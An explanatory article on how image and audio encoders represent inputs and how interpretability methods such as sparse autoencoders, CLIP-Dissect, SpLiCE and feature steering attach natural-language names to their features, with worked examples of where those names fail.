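# Describing what image and audio models represent in human language, and what the descriptions leave out

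## How models represent images and sounds, and how text joins them

Image and audio models are neural networks that sort pictures or recordings, search through them or answer questions about them. Between input and output, they work only with numbers. The numbers a model computes from an input and uses in later steps are its representation of that input. An encoder is the part of the model that turns an image, a sound or a text into a list of numbers, called the embedding of that input. An embedding of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. Two embeddings count as similar when their arrows point in similar directions.

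These numbers don't come with labels. To learn what a model has picked up from a photograph, researchers therefore name parts of the representation in ordinary language, often using a second model that can compare pictures with text. Whether a name fits depends partly on how the model learned to produce the numbers, and some of the most widely used models were trained with text from the start.

### From pixels and sound waves to numbers

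A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the encoder design that many later image models share. The vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position in the picture. It also puts a vector that corresponds to no patch, called the class token, at the front of the sequence.

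All 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version and 32 in the largest. Each layer includes attention, which mixes information between the vectors, so a patch of fur can end up with a different vector beside a dog's ear than beside a coat collar. After the last layer, the class token serves as the embedding of the whole picture. The patch vectors remain available, and researchers can use them to find where in the picture the model detected something.

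A sound recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, which software first converts into a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and pitch along the other. Each cell holds the energy in one band of pitch at one moment. *AST* (Audio Spectrogram Transformer, 2021) measures 128 bands in a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, then cuts the grid into overlapping 16 × 16 patches and processes them like image patches. A ten-second clip yields 1,188 patches. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as human listeners hear them, so the input reflects an assumption about human hearing before training starts.

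### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a single neuron (one of the numbers in a representation) or a direction in the space. Anyone with access to the model can measure a feature's strength for any input. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. No one has found a shared property that explains this. Language models have the same problem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to explain the 307,000 neurons of the text model GPT-2, in which short explanations accounted for more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of them.

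The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions, and found that networks can store more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rarely active, although the features then interfere with each other.

Suppose a representation has two numbers and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first number changes whenever any of the three features is present, so a neuron holding that number responds to three unrelated things. Measuring along the features' directions works better. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, it measures 1 and the others each measure −0.5, and setting negative values to zero removes the error. If the first two features occur together, each at strength 1, each measures only 0.5. The scheme therefore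 works only when features rarely occur together, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats rare features as the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

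A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates a representation *x* as a sum of activation times direction:

$$x \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here each *d* is a learned direction, each *z* is the activation of that feature on this input, and *b* is a constant offset. The activations come from a single layer, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* for each feature and replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the activations,

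$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m),$$

where *x̂* is the reconstruction and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty drives most activations to exactly zero, so a few features must account for each input. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used 24,576 features for image encoders of this kind. Other versions drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few activations.

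To see what a feature stands for, people look at its top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly. Stevens and colleagues start with an image, mark patches of interest, and add up each feature's activations over those patches. They then select the features with the highest totals and retrieve other images that activate those features most.

The list of features an SAE produces varies from run to run. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs of 4,096 features on the same embeddings from different random starts. When the features were matched as closely as possible across the five lists, their average similarity was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical directions. The 512 most active features, which carried about 99% of the total activation, reached 0.92. So the common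 features seem to be properties of the model, while the rare ones may depend heavily on the random start. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also point out that a list can satisfy the method's assumptions (many more features than dimensions, directions nearly at right angles, and few features active at once) and still contain features that no human would recognise.

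### Encoders trained on images alone

The DINO family of encoders learns from pictures without captions. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each. The training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. Both receive crops of the same picture, and the training pushes their outputs towards each other, so that a small corner of a street scene produces an output similar to that of the wider view. The student also learns to predict the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from it.

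This process uses no text, but human categories still influence it through the choice of pictures. Siméoni and colleagues selected about 1.7 billion images from a pool of some 17 billion public Instagram posts, partly by automatic clustering, and added images that resembled those in chosen research datasets. One training batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet, whose pictures people had collected to fit a thousand named classes. The network received these pictures without the class names. The team added a way to align the embeddings with text only after training.

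### Encoders trained with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents CLIP, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and trains both on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Both encoders produce embeddings of the same length in a shared space, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. The team chose the images by their text, searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries built up from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

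The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Contrastive training takes a batch of *N* matching pairs and makes each match more similar than the mismatches in the batch. Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the cosine between image *i* and caption *j*, and τ for a number called the temperature. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

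$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption for image *i*, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption *i*. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting from 0.07 and never going below 0.01.

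Suppose an image has cosine 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with a wrong one, and the temperature is 0.01. Dividing by the temperature gives 30 and 20, and the right caption gets the probability

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{20}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10}}\approx 0.99995$$

This image adds only about 0.00005 to the sum in the loss, so training has almost nothing left to correct. Yet a cosine of 0.30 means an angle of about 73 degrees, which is closer to a right angle than to zero, and the wrong caption is only six degrees further away. Cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 would give exactly the same probability, because the formula depends only on the differences between cosines.

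Real batches are harder, since CLIP trained on 32,768 pairs at a time. If the right caption had a similarity of 0.30 and every wrong one had 0.20, the right caption's probability would be only about 0.40. If the wrong captions were all at 0.10 instead, it would be above 0.9999. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows in small simulations that, more generally, the loss can be close to zero once each item's true partner is also its nearest neighbour, even if the two are still far apart. Images and texts can therefore occupy separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap.

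SigLIP, from Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaces the contest between captions with a yes-or-no question about each pair. The probability that a pair matches is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t s_{ij}+b)}}$$

with a learned scale *t* and a learned offset *b*. The level of the cosine now counts, but only against a threshold that training itself sets. With *t* = 100 and *b* = −25, for instance, a cosine of 0.30 gives a probability of 0.993 and a cosine of 0.20 gives 0.007. Low similarity can pass as a match here as well.

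CLAP applies CLIP's method to sound. *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that turns a ten-second clip into a spectrogram of 1,024 × 64 numbers, then into an embedding of 512 numbers. CLAP models are now used to search for sounds, caption them and score generated audio, according to *COMET* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

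The text that trains such a model may differ considerably from anything a listener wrote. Of the 2.5 million clips that Wu and colleagues gathered, 1.9 million came from a collection with tags but no captions, so they turned the tags into sentences with either a fixed template or a language model. To reduce gender bias, they also replaced "woman" and "man" with "person" in the language model's sentences. Male and female voices still differ at the encoder's input stage, but those captions did not train it to preserve the difference.

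### Classifying by comparison with words

A model with a shared space for images and text can sort images into categories it was not trained to classify. Radford and colleagues put each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", embed the sentences and the image, and choose the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine with the image embedding. Dividing the cosines by the temperature and normalising them, as in the training loss, turns them into probabilities. In 2021 the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly this way, without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples. Wu and colleagues do the same for audio, using "the sound of" followed by the class name.

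The word "crane" alone may mean a bird or a machine, and both are ImageNet classes. Putting class names in a sentence instead of using them alone raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. SigLIP's training would let it give a separate yes or no for every class, but *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people typically normalise its scores over the candidate list, as they do with CLIP's.

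Because this procedure normalises the probabilities to add up to one over the candidate words, it always favours some word, even if none fits well. If the candidates for a picture of a wolf are "dog" and "bicycle", with cosines of 0.30 and 0.20, "dog" gets a probability of 99.995%. That figure reflects how much higher "dog" scored than "bicycle", but is very little indication of how well "dog" describes the picture.

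### Vision-language models, and what captions change

Vision-language models take both images and text as input. The term sometimes includes CLIP, but it more often means systems that write answers, such as chat assistants. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a vision encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process alongside text. When the encoder is CLIP or SigLIP, as it often is, language has shaped the image features twice, first through captions and again when developers train the assembled system on questions and answers.

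It is hard to tell from finished models what the captions contributed, because CLIP and DINO encoders usually learn from very different pictures. Liu and colleagues therefore trained both from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes. The two encoders scored about the same on ImageNet, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. CLIP did better on car models (74.7% to 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% to 43.0%), categories whose members look much alike but have different names. The team also looked for image pairs that one encoder represented as similar and the other did not. CLIP's pairs tended to share a type of object or a piece of printed text, while DINO's tended to share a colour scheme or a visual style.

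The gap narrowed inside a vision-language model. The CLIP version did 7.5 points better at reading text in images, but the two versions were about equal on most other tasks, so a language model can make good use of image features learned without captions. Ten million images is a small training set by current standards, and the versions' relative performance may change with more.

Studies of individual features suggest the same thing, though the evidence is weaker. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The nearest feature they could find in DINOv2, an earlier DINO model, also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the examples that activated it most were lamps. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports features specific to DINOv2 that track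 depth, perspective and corners, and features specific to SigLIP that respond both to a thing and to its printed name. These are hand-picked cases from models with different training data, so they illustrate the controlled result more than they confirm it.

An easy match between a CLIP feature and an English word is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Captions pushed the encoder towards distinctions that English speakers write down, so the close fit between the "Brazil" feature and its name may come from the captions. A feature that follows the brim of a dome formed without captions, so anyone describing it has to find the words afterwards.

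## How a feature is given a name

A label is the word or phrase that a person or a method attaches to a feature. People can write labels by hand after looking at a feature's top-activating examples, but one layer of a model may have thousands of features, so researchers mostly automate the work. An automatic method can use only the words in its source, whether that source is a hand-annotated collection of pictures, a list of common words or the vocabulary of another model.

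### Matching neurons to annotated pictures

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched neurons to a fixed list of concepts (objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours) that people had marked in pictures, pixel by pixel. The networks were convolutional, an older design in which a neuron applies the same small filter across the whole picture and so outputs a map of activations rather than a single number.

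Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, summarise the procedure. The method enlarges a neuron's activation map to the size of the picture and keeps only the places where the activation is among the neuron's top 0.5% across the whole collection. It then compares this region, *M*, with the region *L* that people marked for a concept such as "wheel". The measure is intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas added up over all pictures:

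$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum |M\cap L|}{\sum |M\cup L|}$$

The neuron gets the label if this ratio exceeds 0.04, a lenient threshold. If the two regions each cover 1,000 pixels and share only 80, the ratio is 80/1,920, or about 0.042, and the neuron counts as a wheel detector.

A neuron can only get a label that the annotators used. If nobody marked "moss" in the collection, no neuron can be labeled "moss", and adding that label means marking moss by hand in many pictures. A later version replaced the human marks with the output of a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically, but such a model can also outline only a fixed set of concepts.

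### Matching activations to words

CLIP-Dissect, the method that Oikarinen and Weng propose, needs no marked pictures. It takes the network under study, any collection of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to compute the similarity between every image and every word. Each word now has a row of numbers, one per image.
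2. Run the same images through the network under study and record how strongly the feature responds to each.
3. Choose the word whose row best matches the feature's row.

The network under study does not need to have been trained on text, because the two models only have to process the same images. An invented example of the matching uses four images. The first shows a zebra, the second a striped shirt, and the other two have no stripes.

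| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Correlation with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | |
| "stripes" | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| "zebra" | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| "grass" | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.50 |

The last column uses plain correlation, which is 1 when two rows rise and fall in exact proportion and −1 when one falls as the other rises. With *a* for the feature's activations, *s* for a word's similarities and bars for averages, it is

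$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

The correlation for "stripes" is 0.1175 divided by 0.1176, which is almost perfect, so the feature gets the right label. If "stripes" is not in the list, the method returns "zebra", which has the next highest correlation. It returns this label in the same form, with nothing to show that the right word is missing.

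Oikarinen and Weng prefer a different measure of similarity. They tested several on the neurons of a network's final layer, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one class. Cosine similarity between the rows gave the exact class for 10.4% of neurons, averaged over four image collections. The best measure, SoftWPMI, gave it for 76.8%. One reason may be that CLIP's similarities are nearly all positive, so rows get high cosine scores even when they vary in different ways. In the example, cosine would give "stripes", "zebra" and "grass" scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.71. Oikarinen and Weng also suspect that cosine gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

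SoftWPMI looks only at the 100 images that activate the feature most. For each image *x*, it turns CLIP's similarities into probabilities over the word list, *p*(*t*|*x*) for word *t*, and then computes

$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_x \log\bigl(1+q_x\,(p(t|x)-1)\bigr)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here *q* is the assumed chance that the image is an example of what the feature detects. It falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for all others, which removes them from the sum. The last term estimates how well the word fits the top images of the other neurons in the layer, and penalises words that fit everything. These adjustments do not compensate for words missing from the list. The available words share all the probability, as they do when CLIP classifies images, so if "stripes" is absent, its share goes to the others.

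The test on final-layer neurons also shows how much the word list matters. Oikarinen and Weng used a sentence-embedding model to measure how similar each label was to the true class name. The average similarity was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. Missing images mattered less than missing words. With a collection that contained no dogs or birds, the method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. Presumably CLIP's similarities and the neurons' activations rose and fell together even on pictures of other things.

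A neuron in the first layer of an image classifier got the label "zebra" although it probably detects stripes. Oikarinen and Weng attribute the error to the method's failure to separate a property from the objects that have it, rather than to a missing word. Another first-layer neuron probably responds to blue but got the label "underwater", a mistake that human annotators also made. Readers cannot tell from a label alone which fault produced it.

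A low winning score can at least serve as a warning. Oikarinen and Weng suggest counting a neuron as uninterpretable if its score falls below a cutoff, as 20–30% of the neurons in two networks did. But a low score may mean either that the neuron has no simple function or that the list has no word for its function, and the neuron counts as uninterpretable even if the only problem is a missing word.

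### Rewriting an embedding as a sum of words

CLIP-Dissect names one feature at a time. SpLiCE, from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead describes the CLIP embedding of a whole picture as a short weighted list of words. It works like a sparse autoencoder whose directions are fixed in advance: each direction is the embedding of a word, so it has a name from the start. For an image embedding *z* and word embeddings *c*, SpLiCE looks for weights *w* that minimise

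$$\lVert w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\dots+w_mc_m-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\,(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_m),\qquad w_i\ge 0$$

The team set the penalty so that each image got between 5 and 20 words. They ruled out negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. Before solving, they subtracted the average image embedding from the images and the average word embedding from the words to compensate for the modality gap.

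Bhalla and colleagues' vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. They removed sexually explicit and similar captions, near-duplicates, and phrases whose embedding was close to the average of their two words. They chose this source so that the list would reflect what CLIP could have learned, and a list generated by a language model did worse in their tests. The caption-based list also carries over the habits of people who write captions, as when one black-and-white photograph got the label "blackandwhite bw".

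Each word describes something in the picture, which may not be what the viewer has in mind. "Lilac flowers" is prominent in SpLiCE's decompositions of ImageNet's monarch butterfly pictures, and nearly half of those in the validation set do contain purple flowers, so the label fits the pictures even though it would be wrong as a description of butterflies. For curly-coated retrievers, a breed of black dog with tight curls, SpLiCE gave "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Because SpLiCE adds words together, it can build a description from several related ones, whereas CLIP-Dissect would have to choose one.

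One or two words can't easily describe many of the animals that are ImageNet classes, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary clearly improved classification from the decompositions.

Bhalla and colleagues also list the conditions under which the method would work exactly. Each picture must contain few concepts, and CLIP's embedding must capture those concepts but not incidental details such as lighting and camera angle. The image and text encoders must represent concepts in the same way, and concepts must add up in the embedding. To test the last condition, they placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and fitted the composite's embedding as a weighted sum of the original embeddings. If embeddings averaged, both weights would be 0.5. On ImageNet they were 0.48 and 0.45. But the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 with the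 composite's actual embedding, an angle of about 40 degrees, so addition is a fair but rough approximation.

Zhu and colleagues report that Zhang, Thomaz and Lu extended SpLiCE to the audio model CLAP in 2025, so that a list of words can describe a recording in the same way. Zhu and colleagues caution that describing an embedding with a vocabulary chosen outside the model may lose much of the embedding's information.

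### Writing a caption from top-activating examples

Other methods write a phrase instead of choosing one from a list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which was trained on more than 50,000 human descriptions of neurons, according to *DeViL* (2023). For each neuron, annotators looked at the 15 images that activated it most, with everything masked except the regions where the neuron was active.

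MILAN uses these descriptions to train two models. One estimates how probable a description *s* is given the masked images *E*, and the other how probable it is in general. *CoSy* (2024) explains that MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

$$\log p(s\,|\,E)-\lambda\log p(s)$$

Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.30 given the images and 0.10 in general, while "striped animal" has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01. The images make "animal" three times as probable and "striped animal" ten times as probable. With λ = 1, the formula therefore gives "striped animal" the higher score, even though "animal" is more probable given the images.

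MILAN has no explicit word list, but its annotators' descriptions play a similar role. Oikarinen and Weng found that a version trained only on neurons from a network for recognising places had trouble with neurons for spiders. The annotators also disagree a good deal in their descriptions. Bai, Iyer and colleagues found in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) that labelling every neuron "depictions" matched the human descriptions better than any real method did.

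Bai and colleagues propose Describe-and-Dissect, which trains nothing new and combines existing models:

1. Collect the images that activate the neuron most, including crops around the places where it is active.
2. Have the captioning model BLIP describe each image, and have the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise what the captions share in five candidate labels.
3. Have the image generator Stable Diffusion draw ten pictures for each candidate, run them through the network, and choose a label by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original images.

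For one neuron, the last step replaced a label like "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings". However, the label can only come from the candidates that the captions suggested. If no caption for a stripe detector mentioned a pattern, "zebra" could pass the check, because generated images of zebras would also activate the neuron.

In a study with 2,400 ratings of neuron labels from one network, crowd workers gave Describe-and-Dissect's labels an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection. The workers judged each label against ten images that Describe-and-Dissect had selected, which may have favoured its labels somewhat. The ratings also measure only how well a label fits those ten images, so a highly rated label may still be the wrong name for the neuron.

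The choice of images can shape the labels as much as the choice of words. When Bai and colleagues applied their method to a network that classifies land use in satellite pictures, the method labeled about 42% of the neurons in one layer "fishing". Removing all these neurons did not change the network's accuracy. The image collection mixed satellite pictures with ordinary photographs, so some of these labels may describe kinds of photographs that the network would never receive in use.

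### Naming the features of audio models

The same approaches are possible for audio models, but fewer good tools connect sounds with words. *AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) compares two ways of choosing a label from a list. The first copies CLIP-Dissect but replaces CLIP with CLAP, and compares recordings with words directly. The second uses SALMONN, an audio captioning model, to describe each recording, then compares the description with the candidate words using only a text encoder.

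The second way worked better. On the final layers of three audio classifiers, where the right answers are class names, it found the exact class for 100%, 76% and 58% of neurons, compared with 96%, 74% and 46% for the CLAP version. Wu, Lin and Weng suggest that comparing text with text avoids errors in CLAP's alignment of sound and text. But this version relies on SALMONN's captions, so the label can't include a property of the sound that the captions don't mention.

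AND can also write free-form descriptions. A language model summarises the captions of the recordings that activate a neuron most, then those of the recordings that activate it least. AND then deletes any point from the first summary that also appears in the second. For example, if every recording in the collection is free of noise, "clear sound" appears in both summaries, so AND deletes it.

To judge the results, Wu, Lin and Weng first asked crowd workers to describe what groups of recordings had in common. The answers were unsatisfactory, probably because people find it hard to put such similarities into words. This difficulty is a problem for any method that learns from human descriptions of sound or is checked against them. Wu, Lin and Weng then wrote the descriptions and did the ratings themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, the free summaries averaged 3.49, the labels chosen through captions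 3.24 and those chosen through CLAP 2.73. The most common adjectives in AND's own summaries included "high-pitched", "loud", "clear" and "high-quality", and the last two describe a recording as much as the sound in it.

Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, apply a sparse autoencoder to Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound as input, and name the features it finds. For each feature, they score every clip by multiplying the feature's average activation by the share of the clip during which it is active. This favours clips where the feature persists over clips where it spikes briefly. A clip where the feature is at 10 for a tenth of the time and zero otherwise has an average of 1 and scores 0.1, while a clip where it stays at 0.8 throughout has a lower average but scores 0.8. An audio-language model captions the four highest-scoring clips, and a text model summarises what the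 captions share.

Experts gave 50 of the resulting names an average of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names that Faisal and colleagues produced from raw neurons. The 50 features came from a filtered set, since the team had kept only the 5,000 autoencoder features whose top clips CLAP judged most alike, relative to their lowest-scoring clips. If a feature tracks something that CLAP doesn't represent, its clips may look unrelated and the feature may never get a name.

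Some properties of sound can be described without captions because software can measure them. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains linear maps between the features of audio generators and measured pitch, loudness and timbre. The terms come from acoustics, and a set of weights, instead of a sentence, describes how a feature relates to pitch. The method works only for quantities that someone has already defined.

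### Steering a feature over a blank image

A description based on a feature's top-activating examples can include anything those examples share, even things that don't affect the feature. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use no examples. They give a vision-language model a completely white picture, change the strength of one feature inside its vision encoder, and ask the language model what it sees.

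In detail, they add the feature's direction *d*, multiplied by a strength α, to the representation *h* at every position *j* of a chosen layer:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j+\alpha d$$

The encoder processes the altered numbers as usual and passes the result to the language model, along with a prompt to describe the highlighted element in the image in one sentence. If the feature stands for branches, the language model should describe branches even though the picture is blank. The words come from the language model, which has learned to describe pictures from this encoder's output. So the method requires an encoder that already feeds a language model able to put the property into words.

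The team tested this on features from the encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. For comparison, they had the models describe each feature's five top-activating images, with the relevant regions either isolated by a mask or coloured by a heatmap. They also tried a hybrid method, showing the models these images while steering the feature. To score a description, they had an image generator draw pictures from it and computed the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random ImageNet picture does, which would be about 0.5 for a useless description.

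| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering over a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images, masked | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, masked | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst on this measure, and the hybrid did best. Steering did about as well as the top images on another measure, which is how much the region a description picks out overlaps with the region where the feature is active. Even with the best of the three descriptions for each Gemma 3 feature, only about 5,000 of 7,690 active features met the team's minimum scores.

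A language model might invent something when shown a blank picture. Without any steering, the largest version of Gemma 3 described the white image as a stylised bird in flight, while two smaller versions correctly reported white space. To test whether the descriptions depended on the features, Ferrando and colleagues also steered with random directions of the same length. On a sample of 1,000 features, the descriptions scored 0.44 with random directions and 0.69 with the real ones, so they do depend on the feature, though any single description could still be invented. Although the largest model made up the bird, larger language models gave better descriptions on average.

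Steering helps most where the top images mislead. From one feature's top images, the model wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. With heatmaps, the descriptions from top images mislabeled 125 background features as animals, and the hybrid still mislabeled 116. With masks, the numbers were 23 and 12, so hiding the surroundings prevented most of these errors without any steering. The counts don't measure how common the error is in general, because the team chose features on which the two methods disagreed.

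The naming method may also affect what people conclude about a model. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* reported depth and perspective features as specific to DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues searched their steering descriptions for such features and found some in Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder that seem to represent both properties. These are only two examples, but they suggest that some properties seem absent from caption-trained encoders because the naming method misses them.

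### One name for each feature

Nearly all of these methods give each feature one label, and most base it on the feature's strongest responses: four clips in AR&D, five images in the comparison by Ferrando and colleagues, and 100 in CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and Weng found that labels fitted the 0.1% of images with the strongest responses quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fitted these larger groups better than object labels did, perhaps because the collection had few pictures of any particular object.

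Longer labels can help when one feature represents several concepts. Oikarinen and Weng tried pairs of words, and Bai and colleagues found that a generated phrase can cover several concepts. Neither approach helps when one concept is spread over several features.

In music, moving a C major chord up by a semitone gives a C♯ major chord, which changes the pitch but not the type of chord. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) treats "major chord" as what a group of features has in common, rather than as the meaning of any one of them. A method that labels features separately could name each chord in the group correctly, from C major to B major, and never produce the label "major chord".

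## What would make a name correct

The naming methods return a label for almost any feature, right or wrong. Checking one is harder than it sounds, partly because "right" can mean several things. Someone who labels a feature "dog" may be making any of these claims:

- Presence: the feature is active when a picture shows a dog.
- Absence: the feature is inactive when a picture shows no dog.
- Effect: changing the feature changes the model's behaviour as the concept "dog" would.
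- Boundary: the model draws the line between dogs and everything else where people draw it.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses an imaginary neuron and six pictures to separate presence from absence. The pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Share of pictures with the concept that activate the neuron | Share of activating pictures that show the concept | Intersection over union |
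|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Papers call the two shares precision and recall, but which share gets which name varies. For "dog", the presence claim holds perfectly, but the absence and boundary claims fail because the cat also activates the neuron. Suppose the model uses this neuron to determine whether a photograph was taken in a home. Strengthening it then makes the answer "living room" more likely but not the answer "dog", so the effect claim fails too. Testing the neuron only on pictures of dogs would not reveal these failures.

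Even "pet", which has a perfect score in every column, could be wrong for borderline cases. The six pictures include no toy dog and no pet snake. If the neuron responds to a toy dog but not to a pet snake, the model groups things differently than people do, and we couldn't tell from these pictures.

### Properties that occur together

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit parts" fits just as well. Pointing at more rabbits doesn't show which is right, because anyone who sees a rabbit also sees its parts.

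A feature's top-activating examples can fit more than one name. If they all show a bird on a branch, then "bird", "branch" and "bird on a branch" all fit, though testing the feature on a picture of an empty branch would narrow the choice. Other properties always occur together. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, so the names "three sides" and "three angles" predict a feature's activity on triangles equally well, and no picture of a triangle can show which one the feature detects.

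*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) turns the problem into a test for vision-language models. A model sees one picture that shows an unfamiliar concept and a few that don't, then decides whether new pictures show it. In the test, a concept is a set of attributes, and a picture shows the concept if it has all of them.

Suppose the positive example is a cat-shaped animal with a furry texture and a spotted pattern. These three attributes allow seven concepts: each attribute alone, each pair, and all three together. A negative example that is furry and spotted but shaped like a horse rules out "furry", "spotted" and "furry and spotted". The four remaining concepts all include the cat shape. In the synthetic part of the test, each concept consists of a single attribute, so only "cat-shaped" remains.

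This part has 1,809 problems, each with two new pictures that show the concept and six that don't. Ogata and colleagues average the accuracy on the two groups of pictures, so guessing gives 0.5. Without further guidance, Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.748 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.714. When the prompt added that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the concept, they scored 0.904 and 0.886.

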